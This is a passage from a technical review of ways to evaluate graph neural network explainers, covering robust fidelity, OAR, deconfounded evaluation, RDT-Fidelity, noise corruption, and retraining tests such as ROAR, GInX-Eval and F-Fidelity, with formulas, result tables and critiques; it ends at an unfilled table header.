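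In one TR3 graph, the model assigned "house" a probability of 0.21 when given only the true house, but 0.70 when given a less informative subgraph. Across the dataset, the score was 0.958 for full graphs and 0.438 for the true motifs alone, while guessing among the three classes would give 0.33. On MNIST superpixels, which are handwritten digits converted to graphs, the score fell from 0.982 to 0.408.

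### A definition that needs no cut graphs

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, start from a definition of a good explanation that avoids the problem. Let $\Psi(G)$ be the explanation of graph $G$, and $\hat Y$ the GNN's prediction. The explanation is good if

$$\sum_{s} P(\Psi(G) = s)\; I(\hat Y; G \mid s \subseteq G) \;\le\; \zeta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\Psi(G)| \le k$$

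for a small $\zeta$ and a small number of edges $k$. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the rest of the graph still reveals about the prediction once we know that the graph contains the subgraph $s$. If the answer is "almost nothing", the explanation is sufficient.

For a GNN that is always certain, $I$ is the entropy of its predictions over all graphs that contain $s$. If the GNN predicts the same class for 99% of the graphs that contain the motif, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If its predictions for graphs that contain some background pattern are split evenly between two classes, the entropy is 1 bit.

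All of these graphs are whole graphs from the data distribution, so the GNN is never run on a fragment. Nobody can compute the quantity in practice, because there are far too many possible graphs. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask whether scores that are easier to compute at least rank explanations in the same order. They show that Fid+ minus Fid− does so in a simple case where the GNN is always correct, even on fragments.

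Zheng and colleagues also construct a case where fidelity fails. A GNN predicts class 1 only if the graph contains a particular cycle through all its nodes and has a normal number of edges. The cycle is the ideal explanation, but it has too few edges by itself, so the GNN switches to class 0 both when it is given only the cycle and when the cycle is removed. The difference between Fid+ and Fid− is therefore zero. They calculate that a large random subset of edges scores higher. This looks like a mistake, because a random split almost certainly leaves neither part with the whole cycle, which again gives zero. Even so, the score is no use here, because it ties the ideal explanation with a random one.

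They also prove that if a classifier is nearly perfect, a good explanation of the task is close to a good explanation of the classifier, which would justify using planted motifs as ground truth for judging explainers. The proof assumes that if one graph's explanation appears inside a second graph, it is also the second graph's explanation. Zheng and colleagues state that this assumption holds for MUTAG, but a molecule with both an NO₂ and an NH₂ group contradicts it, because the molecule would need two different explanations.

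### Two cases where the wrong subgraph wins

Zheng and colleagues picked one graph from BA-2Motifs and one from MUTAG, and compared each graph's true explanation with a wrong one that differs from it by ten edits. The last two columns show their corrected scores, which the next part explains.

| Graph | Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | true | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
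| BA-2Motifs | wrong | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG | true | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| MUTAG | wrong | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

On the BA-2Motifs graph, the GNN's confidence held whether it received only the motif or everything except the motif. Both ordinary scores are close to zero for both explanations, and the wrong explanation scores slightly better. On the MUTAG molecule, the wrong explanation looks excellent, because it has a large Fid+ and the GNN loses almost no confidence when it receives only that part of the molecule. When the GNN receives only the true group, its confidence falls by 0.627.

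The MUTAG case is weaker evidence than it looks. The "true" explanation is the NO₂ or NH₂ group, but the GNN classified only 81% of test molecules correctly, so it may have relied on something else. In that case, the ordinary scores could be correct. The BA-2Motifs case is more convincing because that GNN reached 99% accuracy.

### Robust fidelity: removing a little at a time

Retraining tests such as GInX-Eval and F-Fidelity deal with strange inputs by training the model on altered graphs. Robust fidelity leaves the model alone and keeps the inputs close to normal. Zheng and colleagues replace the two cuts with random partial ones:

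$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))_y\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))_y\big]$$

$E_\alpha$ picks each edge independently with probability $\alpha$. Robust Fid+ uses $E_{\alpha_1}$ to pick which edges of the explanation $S$ to remove, and robust Fid− keeps $S$ and uses $E_{\alpha_2}$ to pick which other edges to keep. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores, while $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ removes no edges. The paper uses $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and averages over 50 random draws.

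With these settings, robust Fid− on the motif in the 20-edge graph leaves 18.4 edges on average. At that size, GNN A returns 0.89, up from 0.80, and GNN B returns 0.86, up from 0.14. By this measure, the motif is now sufficient for both GNNs to nearly the same degree.

In the running example, the earlier table of random draws shows that confidence drops by 0.05 when the graph loses one motif edge, 0.15 when it loses two and 0.30 when it loses three. Losing background edges causes no drop. The robust scores are as follows.

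| Explanation | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's four edges (m1, m2, m3, b1) | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| The whole motif | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Four background edges | 0.000 | 0.023 |

The order is right, but the numbers are tiny. About two-thirds of the draws for robust Fid+ remove none of the four edges, and most of the others remove one. The score is therefore close to 0.1 times the sum of the drops from deleting each edge separately.

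Removing only a few edges at a time is a serious limitation if edges can substitute for each other. Suppose the GNN still works with any one motif edge missing but fails with two missing. Robust Fid+ would be almost zero for the correct explanation, because with four edges only about one draw in twenty removes two or more. A larger $\alpha_1$ would reveal the dependence, but it would also make the inputs less like those the model has seen.

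#### Reported results

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues damaged the true explanation by dropping some of its edges and adding others. They then computed the rank correlation between each score and the damaged explanation's edit distance from the true one. Since a larger distance means a worse explanation, the ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+ and +1 for Fid−.

| GNN and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
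|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

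(Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are node-classification benchmarks that attach cycles or 3-by-3 grids to a binary tree.)

The improvement is large, but near-perfect correlations are easier to reach here than they seem. Each correlation compares averages over a few levels of damage, and averaging cancels most of the noise in individual explanations. The results are stronger evidence that robust fidelity can tell a good set of explanations from a clearly worse one than that it can judge a single explanation.

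Every fidelity score ranks explanations backwards for the GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly there because it was designed for graph classification. But its test accuracy on Tree-Grid was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the GCN, whose robust scores ranked explanations perfectly. The GIN may instead have learned to recognise grid nodes by something other than the whole grid, in which case the ground truth would be wrong.

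The ranking also depends on $\alpha$. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust Fid+ turns positive once $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.2, so a modest increase reverses the ranking. Nobody can tune $\alpha$ this way on real data, because the true explanation is unknown. As a partial check, Zheng and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on BA-2Motifs graphs and their fragments. In its compressed representation, the ordinary fragments lay far from the original graphs, while graphs that had lost a tenth of the relevant edges lay among the originals.

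Robust fidelity needs no training and treats the GNN as a black box. With 50 draws, it took 4 to 17 times as long to compute as the ordinary scores, but its average scores were already steady with 10 draws.

Robust fidelity doesn't remove the bias toward large explanations, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Marking all 20 edges gives a robust Fid+ of 0.023 and a robust Fid− of zero, the same as marking only the motif. Subtracting robust Fid− from robust Fid+ introduces another size effect, because a tenth of a small explanation is far fewer edges than a tenth of the rest of the graph. This may be why the difference is negative for both the true MUTAG explanation (−0.211) and the wrong one (−0.296).

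### OAR and SimOAR

Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, developed a similar test from research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to flip a model's prediction. If an explanation contains everything that matters, changes elsewhere should have little effect. They first considered measuring the smallest number of edge changes outside the explanation that would flip the prediction. That number is hard to find, and it doesn't exist if no such changes flip the prediction. They instead made random changes outside the explanation and measured how confident the model remained on average.

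OAR (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness) works in four steps:

1. Train a variational graph autoencoder (VGAE) on the dataset, so that it learns to reconstruct normal graphs.
2. Hold the explanation fixed and delete a set number of random edges from the rest of the graph. Repeat this to get many altered graphs $G'_i$.
3. Feed each altered graph to the GNN to get its confidence in the original class $c$, and to the VGAE to get a reconstruction loss $L_i$, which should be high for strange graphs.
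4. Average the confidences, giving strange graphs less weight:

$$\mathrm{OAR} = \sum_i w_i\, f(G'_i)_c, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

A graph with twice the loss gets half the weight, so strange graphs still count.

SimOAR omits the VGAE, weights all altered graphs equally and relies on deleting only a small share of the edges. This makes it nearly the same test as robust Fid−, except that it reports the model's remaining confidence instead of the fall in confidence. If SimOAR deletes two edges at a time in the running example, the explainer's four edges score 0.894 and four background edges score 0.873.

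Fang and colleagues compared six explainers on four datasets and checked whether each metric ranked them in the same order as recall of the ground truth. They report the agreement as a Kendall correlation, but the values match the share of explainer pairs in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5 instead of 0. Six explainers make 15 pairs, and the values convert to the following counts of correctly ordered pairs.

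| Metric | BA3 | TR3 | MNIST superpixels | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the explanation alone | 11 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| OAR | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| SimOAR | 14 | 13 | 14 | 12 |

BA3 is a synthetic dataset with planted motifs. The plain removal test is only a little better than guessing overall, and it is worse than guessing on the digits. OAR gets 58 of 60 pairs right, and SimOAR gets 53.

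Agreement seems weaker at the level of individual explanations. On four node-classification benchmarks, Fang and colleagues report values of 0.44 to 0.56 for OAR and 0.43 to 0.54 for SimOAR, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for plain removal. They call these values "normalized", which doesn't make clear whether they are also shares of pairs, which would make them close to guessing, or ordinary correlations, which would make them moderate.

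SimOAR took only about a millisecond per graph, though that was about seven times as long as plain removal. OAR took 11 to 14 times as long as plain removal, and on the 70,000 graphs of digits, training the VGAE accounted for 94% of its total running time. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR over OAR, partly because users don't have to trust a second opaque network.

Neither version tests necessity, because neither removes any of the explanation. If a graph contains two copies of the motif, deleting a few edges will rarely break both, and even a useless explanation will score well. Despite the name, the deletions are random rather than adversarial, so a single crucial edge outside the explanation has little effect on the average if most draws miss it.

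### Deconfounded evaluation: completing the graph with a generator

Wu and colleagues' deconfounded subgraph evaluation (DSE) still removes everything outside the explanation. It then uses a generative model to build complete graphs around the explanation and averages the GNN's output over them.

They justify this with causal inference. In their account, the shift from full graphs to fragments is a confounder, meaning that it influences both which subgraph gets evaluated and what the GNN predicts. They can't measure the shift directly, so they use Pearl's front-door adjustment, which estimates an effect through an intermediate variable. Here that variable is the completed graph $G^*$:

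$$P(Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid S) \sum_{S'} P(Y \mid G^*, S')\, P(S')$$

The outer sum runs over possible completions of $S$, and the inner sum runs over the subgraphs $S'$ that each completion might have come from. For a fixed GNN, the inner sum should make no difference, although Wu and colleagues regard it as their advantage over methods that simply average over completions. The prediction depends only on the graph the GNN receives, so $P(Y \mid G^*, S')$ is the same for every $S'$, and the formula reduces to the simple average.

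The quality of the result therefore depends on the generator, another variational autoencoder. It learns to restore edges missing at random, while a second network tries to distinguish its output from real graphs. An additional term in the training objective pulls graphs of the same class together.

#### How the generator can mislead

Fang and colleagues describe a bias that generators can learn from the data. In their mutagenicity dataset, harmless chlorine atoms tend to occur alongside the NH₂ group. If an explanation contains only chlorine, the generator may add NH₂, and the GNN then correctly predicts "mutagenic". The chlorine gets a high score even though the evidence for the prediction was the NH₂ that the generator added.

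DSE's generator adds to this risk. Its encoder receives the full graph as well as the explanation, so the generator may put back what the explainer left out. In the running example, if the motif is a square, m1, m2 and m3 already touch all four corners, so the generator could add m4 and the explainer would get credit for an edge it missed.

The generator can add edges only between nodes already in the explanation, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. Completion adds no nodes, so a small explanation stays small and the shift in graph size remains.

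#### Conflicting results

In their own tests, Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers by DSE and by precision against the ground truth. The rank correlation was 0.943 on both TR3 and the MNIST graphs, compared with 0.011 and −0.142 for plain removal. On a dataset of movie reviews, where 70 volunteers judged the explanations, the correlation was 0.714 for DSE and 0.657 for plain removal. The explanation for one review included "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". Its score for negative sentiment rose from 0.385 by itself to 0.913 over 50 completions.

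The MNIST ranking depends on very small differences. The six explainers' DSE scores run from 10.77% to 12.27%, when guessing among ten digits would give 10%, and two of the scores are only 0.01 points apart. Completing the true motifs also recovered only part of the score lost to the cut. On TR3, the score rose from 0.438 to 0.603, compared with 0.958 for full graphs. For individual GNNExplainer explanations on MNIST, the correlation between DSE and precision was only 0.17, up from −0.11 with plain removal.

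Fang and colleagues found no advantage to using DSE. It put 35 of the 60 explainer pairs in the right order, compared with 37 for plain removal, and only 3 of 15 on the MNIST graphs. They used two different explainers and probably different GNNs, which may account for some of the gap. Still, DSE almost reproduced the true ranking in one study and almost reversed it in another, so it isn't reliable enough to decide between explainers. It was also the slowest of the methods they timed, taking 14 to 16 times as long as plain removal.

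### RDT-Fidelity: filling the gap with random features

*Zorro* takes a simpler approach to node features. It keeps the selected features, replaces all the others with random values, and checks whether the GNN's predicted class survives. RDT-Fidelity, named after rate-distortion theory, is the probability that it does:

$$\mathrm{RDT}(S) = P_Z\big[\hat y(X_S, Z) = \hat y(X)\big]$$

where $X_S$ are the selected features and $Z$ are random values for the rest.

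Replacing features with zero, the usual choice, can mislead. Suppose a GNN adds up the features of four nodes and predicts class 1 if the total is at least 0. With every feature replaced by zero, the total is 0 and the GNN still predicts class 1. The empty explanation therefore counts as sufficient, but only because a total of 0 meets the threshold. If one of the features is replaced by −1 instead, the total falls below 0 and the prediction changes.

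Replacing missing features with random values avoids relying on one arbitrary replacement, but an empty explanation still scores above zero. Suppose each missing feature is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 3. The GNN then predicts class 1 for 76% of completely random inputs, so the empty explanation has an RDT-Fidelity of 0.76. Selecting one node with a feature of 3 raises the score to 0.95, which an evaluator needs to compare with 0.76 to interpret.

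The method requires no training and runs the GNN only once for each random filling. The evaluator must choose a distribution for the random values, which can bring the OOD problem back. If the evaluator draws each value independently, an atom might have features that no element has, or a document might contain a combination of words that nobody would write.

RDT-Fidelity also leaves the edges in place, so it can't test an explanation made of edges. On BA-2Motifs, where every feature equals 1, replacement values drawn from the data would be identical to the originals, so every explanation, including an empty one, would get a perfect score.

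The *Zorro* explainer scored higher than its competitors on RDT-Fidelity, as expected, since it searches for explanations that score well on it. It also did best in other tests, including a retraining test, which is better evidence that the measure tracks something useful.

### NICE: replacing messages with noise

The newest proposal, from August 2026, changes what happens inside the GNN. Many explainers and evaluators silence an edge by multiplying its message by a number $\rho_e$ between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues point out that this also shrinks the overall scale of the messages. If $\eta_e$ is edge $e$'s share of the total squared length of all messages in a layer, masking multiplies that total by

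$$\sum_e \rho_e^2\, \eta_e$$

If the 20 edges in the running example carry messages of equal length, keeping only four edges preserves 20% of the total message length. The next layer then starts from weaker representations. In experiments with the true explanations, the gap between masked and normal messages persisted or grew from layer to layer.

Their alternative, noise corruption, replaces the message $m_e$ with

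$$\sqrt{\rho_e}\; m_e + \sqrt{1-\rho_e}\;\epsilon_e$$

where $\epsilon_e$ is a vector of the same length as $m_e$ that points in a random direction. At $\rho_e = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho_e = 0$ it is pure noise. The expected squared length stays the same in between. This requires access to the GNN's internal messages and many runs per explanation (50 in the comparison below), but no generator.

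Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of corruption, keeping either the true edges or an equal number of random ones. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the original prediction. In a useful sufficiency test, the fall should be smaller when the true edges are kept than when random ones are.

| Dataset | Masking, true edges | Masking, random edges | Noise, true edges | Noise, random edges |
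|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Benzene | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Alkane-carbonyl | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In the first two datasets, the GNN has to count a molecule's rings or find a ring of more than six atoms. On both, noise disturbs its predictions much less than masking does, which Luo and colleagues count as a success. But a small disturbance is useful to an evaluator only if its size depends on which edges remain. On Rings-Max, masking separated the true edges from random ones by 0.12, and noise erased the difference. Rings-Count is a weak test of both methods because the true edges make up 61% of the graph, so any random set of that size overlaps with them heavily. The true edges beat the random ones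 on three of the six datasets with masking, and also on three with noise.

Replacing a GNN's messages with random noise can give it inputs as unfamiliar as removing the messages would. Many GNNs pass their representations through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their messages may never contain negative values, while a vector in a random direction usually does. Even if each random message has the same length as the one it replaces, their sum can have a different length. Sixteen messages of length 1 that point the same way add up to a vector of length 16, but in random directions they typically add up to one of length about 4.

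Luo and colleagues acknowledge that noise has a mixed effect on predictions, and they don't offer noise as a metric by itself. They use it inside an explainer, also called NICE, that learns which messages it must restore to recover the original prediction. On eight benchmarks, its recall of the ground truth was 8.67% higher on average than that of the best competitor. This result supports training an explainer with noise, but it doesn't show that noise can be used to evaluate explanations from other methods.

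## Retraining the model after removing the explanation

Unlike the corrections so far, retraining tests change the model. They alter every graph in the dataset, train the model on the altered graphs, and measure its accuracy on altered graphs that it has not seen. Because the model has been trained on graphs like these, a fall in accuracy most likely means that the alteration removed information. However, the retrained model is different from the one that the explainer explained.

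### ROAR

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR (remove and retrain). They use an explainer to score every pixel in every training and test image, replace the top-scoring share with the average colour, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. Accuracy should fall faster for a better explainer as the share of replaced pixels grows.

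One of their experiments strongly supports retraining. A network that classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

They also built a toy dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though only useless features were being removed. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

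On three photograph datasets, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of saliency) all did worse than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the original one, and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is removed. They therefore tested several removal levels and looked for sudden drops. They also tried keeping the top pixels and removing the rest, but this barely distinguished between the explainers.

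### GInX-Eval

*GInX-Eval*, by Amara, El-Assady and Ying, adapts ROAR to graph classification, and fine-tunes the existing GNN instead of training a new one. For each explainer, the procedure is:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test graph, and rank each graph's edges by score.
2. Delete the top share $t$ of the edges from every graph.
3. Fine-tune the GNN on the altered training graphs, for up to 200 epochs.
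4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test graphs.
5. Repeat for $t$ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on.

The GInX score is the error rate after fine-tuning:

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{TestAcc}(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f_t(G_i \setminus S_i^t) = y_i\big)$$

Here $f_t$ is the GNN fine-tuned at level $t$, $S_i^t$ is the top share of edges in graph $i$, and $y_i$ is the true label. The paper treats scores near 1 as ideal, but a GNN with no information about two equally common classes is still right half the time, so the practical ceiling is about 0.5. The starting point also varies, because GInX(0) is the original GNN's error rate. The rise from GInX(0) is therefore easier to interpret than the score itself.

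According to the text, each level starts from the original GNN, but the pseudocode overwrites the model each time, so the GNN fine-tuned at 10% becomes the starting point for 20%. Restarting from the original is safer because otherwise the result at one level depends on all the earlier levels.

#### EdgeRank

A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to increases in error that come early:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

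If accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.5 as soon as the first tenth of the edges goes, EdgeRank is 0.5. If the same fall comes only at the last step, from 80% to 90%, it is 0.1. Collecting the terms gives a simpler form:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = 0.1\sum_{t=0.1}^{0.8}\mathrm{GInX}(t) + 0.2\,\mathrm{GInX}(0.9) - \mathrm{GInX}(0)$$

EdgeRank is the average GInX score over the nine levels, with the last counted twice, minus the starting value. It summarises the GInX curve in one number, so it isn't independent evidence about an explainer.

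The later workshop version of *GInX-Eval* renames the score HomophilicRank and keeps the formula. It adds the claim that a high score means the explainer gives correlated edges similar importance. This is only partly true. If either of two edges is enough to reveal the class, accuracy falls only when both are removed, so an explainer scores higher by ranking both near the top. But the formula depends only on the order of removal. Importance values of 0.90 and 0.60 for the two edges give the same result as 0.90 and 0.89 if no other edge comes between them, and giving both edges equally low importance does not raise the score.

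#### Datasets and removal levels

Amara and colleagues tested twelve explainers on six datasets. They used two architectures, GIN and GAT, but dropped GAT on the two synthetic datasets because it did little better than guessing there.

| Dataset | Graphs | Accuracy of the GIN | Ground truth's share of edges | Level for comparing explainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.216 | 0.3 |
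| BA-HouseGrid | 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.065 | 0.1 |
| MUTAG | 2,951 | 0.907 | 0.039 | 0.1 |
| Benzene | 12,000 | 0.999 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| MNISTbin | 14,780 | 0.995 | 0.235 | 0.3 |
| BBBP | 2,039 | 0.835 | none available | 0.3 |

In BA-HouseGrid, their own dataset, each graph has two to five houses or two to five grids. Neither shape contains the other, whereas in BA-2Motifs the house contains the cycle. MNISTbin keeps only the digits 0 and 1 from the MNIST superpixel graphs, and BBBP records whether compounds cross the blood-brain barrier.

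The last column deals with the problem that some explainers give most edges a score of zero. Once the evaluator has removed all the edges with positive scores, any further removal is arbitrary. Amara and colleagues therefore say that the comparison should stop before any method runs out of edges with positive scores. But they round the ground truth's share of the edges up to the next tenth, which breaks this rule for the ground truth itself. On MUTAG, the ground truth covers 3.9% of the edges on average and the comparison removes 10%, so about 61% of the edges removed for the ground truth are arbitrary. On BA-HouseGrid, the figure is 35%.

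### Three controls

The study includes three artificial explainers called Random, Truth and Inverse. Random gives edges random scores, Truth marks the known correct explanation, and Inverse marks everything else. A sound test should rank Truth first and Inverse last.

Ordinary faithfulness, measured by giving the original GNN only the explanation, failed this check badly. Random had the best score on BA-2Motifs, and Inverse was best by a wide margin on MNISTbin. Amara and colleagues attribute these results to unfamiliar inputs. Mask size accounts for them at least as well, because they kept the controls' full masks but cut the real explainers' masks to ten edges. On MNISTbin, Inverse keeps about 76% of the graph and Truth keeps 24%, so the GNN's output should change less under Inverse even if unfamiliar inputs don't affect the GNN. Random gives nearly every edge some weight, so its full mask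 leaves nearly the whole graph in place.

The check on removal is better evidence. When Amara and colleagues removed edges from BA-HouseGrid without fine-tuning, accuracy fell under all three controls, even Inverse, which removes only background edges at first. With fine-tuning, the controls came out in the order the test should produce. Truth caused a sharp fall in accuracy after 10% of the edges were removed, Random began to do damage after 20%, and Inverse did no damage.

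#### Results for the explainers

In the first version of the paper, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion (which removes parts of the input one at a time), RCExplainer and PGExplainer removed edges that were less informative than those Random removed. The workshop version leaves Integrated Gradients out of this list. GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer, GSAT and D4Explainer did about as well as Random and Truth, although the workshop version limits this finding for GSAT to the non-synthetic datasets.

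None of these results shows an explainer clearly beating the random baseline. The main results also don't support a claim, in an appendix to both versions, that only "generative" explainers, which learn from the whole dataset how to explain a graph, can beat random. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did comparatively well but aren't generative, while PGExplainer and RCExplainer are generative and lost to Random.

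The MNISTbin results provide almost no evidence for or against the explainers. GInX scores there rose by only about 0.01, probably because the node features already contain the position and brightness of each image patch, so the GNN hardly needs edges.

### What a tie with random means

If Truth, the known answer, doesn't beat Random on a dataset, an explainer can't be expected to either. According to the first version of the paper, Random did about as much damage as Truth on every dataset except Benzene. According to the workshop version, the exception was BA-HouseGrid, and the check described above does separate Truth from Random there. Whichever version is right, the test has separated correct explanations from random ones on at most two of the datasets. On the others, an explainer may tie with Random because the test is weak, not because the explainer is.

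The number of motifs probably explains part of the pattern. A BA-2Motifs graph has one motif, which a random 30% cut usually damages, as the earlier overlap calculation showed, but a BA-HouseGrid graph has several. A six-edge house keeps all its edges after a random 10% cut with probability $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, so the cut damages both houses in a two-house graph only 22% of the time, whereas a cut based on Truth can remove every motif.

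#### Substitute evidence

An explainer that does worse than Random is more worrying than one that ties with it, but its explanations may still be faithful. Suppose that in the 20-edge example, m1 and m2 together are enough to identify the class, as are m3 and m4, but the original GNN uses only m1 and m2. A perfectly faithful explainer ranks those two first, followed by two background edges. After the evaluator deletes all four, fine-tuning can teach the GNN to use m3 and m4, and accuracy recovers completely.

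Four random edges do more harm. They hit both pairs with probability

$$1 - 2\,\frac{\binom{18}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} + \frac{\binom{16}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} = 1 - \frac{6120}{4845} + \frac{1820}{4845} \approx 0.11$$

About 11% of the graphs have no usable evidence left, so the GNN's predictions on them are no better than chance. The random baseline therefore gets a higher GInX score than an explanation that is exactly right about the original GNN.

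Real datasets seem to contain substitutes for the removed explanation. On MUTAG, the fine-tuned GNN was still about 85% accurate on molecules with a random half of their edges removed, compared with 91% on intact molecules.

The same problem affects *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), which retrains GNNs on the explanations alone and on what remains of the graphs without them. It divides each retrained GNN's accuracy by the original GNN's, calling the ratio Reproducibility+ for the explanations and Reproducibility− for the remainder. Across seven explainers and six datasets, Reproducibility− stayed high even after the top-ranked edges were removed, and *GNNX-BENCH* concludes that explainers "hardly capture the real cause" of predictions. But Reproducibility− would also stay high with perfect explanations if the retrained GNN could learn to predict the labels from other evidence in the remainder.

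#### When the gap gives the answer away

A retrained model can also learn from the shape of the removed region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explainer marks the object, and the evaluator blanks it out. The retrained network can then use the position of the blank patch to answer correctly, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good explainer gets a bad score.

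They separate the effects using mutual information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third offsets the second but vanishes if the network can detect exactly which pixels are missing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network trained on the masks alone reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on full images.

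Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which hides the mask. With this replacement, the rankings of explainers with and without retraining nearly agree (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal), so Rong and colleagues drop the retraining. In a graph, there is no similarly obvious replacement for a deleted edge.

Removing edges from a graph can leak its class in the same way. Suppose every graph has 20 edges, and one class contains a four-edge square while the other contains a three-edge triangle. Deleting exactly these motifs leaves 16 edges in the first class and 17 in the second, so a GNN can learn to identify the class by counting edges. *GInX-Eval* removes a fixed share of edges from every graph, which prevents this leak but not others, such as the number of nodes that lost edges. Training a GNN on the masks alone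 would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include it.

The leak is probably worse when edges stay in the graph with zero weight. In the paper's GIN, the layer adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's representation, so an edge of weight zero still carries a message, and its weight shows that the explainer marked it. With this kind of removal, GInX scores rose by only about 0.01, and for the weaker explainers they fell because accuracy improved. Amara and colleagues prefer hard removal, which deletes the edges and changed the scores about ten times as much.

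### F-Fidelity: one fine-tuning for every explainer

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine fine-tuning with the partial removal used in their earlier robust fidelity. They fine-tune a copy of the model once, on inputs from which they have randomly removed up to a share $\beta$. This step doesn't use the explainers, so the model can't learn the shape of any explainer's masks, and the same copy can be used to evaluate every explainer.

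To evaluate an explanation, they then remove a random part of it, never exceeding the share that the copy saw during fine-tuning. Written for graphs, the necessity score is

$$\mathrm{FFid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[f_r(G_i)=y_i\big] - P\big[f_r(G_i\setminus R_i)=y_i\big]\Big), \qquad |R_i| = \min\big(\alpha|S_i|,\; \beta|E_i|\big)$$

where $f_r$ is the fine-tuned copy, $S_i$ the explanation, $E_i$ all the edges, and $R_i$ a random set of edges from the explanation. The sufficiency score, FFid−, removes edges from the rest of the graph under the same cap.

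The cap also counters the bias toward large explanations. In the 20-edge example, $\beta = 0.1$ allows at most two removals. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an explainer that ranks the four motif edges first, an explanation of two edges loses one motif edge, and an explanation of four loses two. With eight edges, the evaluator still removes only two, and on average one of them is a motif edge. If the explanation is the whole graph, the average falls to 0.4 motif edges. The score should therefore peak at four edges, the true size. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming an ideal ranking and a fine-tuned model that perfectly handles removals up to the cap.

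#### Tests on images, sensors and text

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on images, sensor recordings and text, but not on graphs. They took one explainer's output, replaced growing shares of it with noise, and checked whether each metric gave the noisier versions lower scores. The table gives the rank correlation between noise and score (ideally −1) when they removed the top-ranked pixels.

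| Images and explainer | Fid+ | ROAR | Robust Fid+ | FFid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
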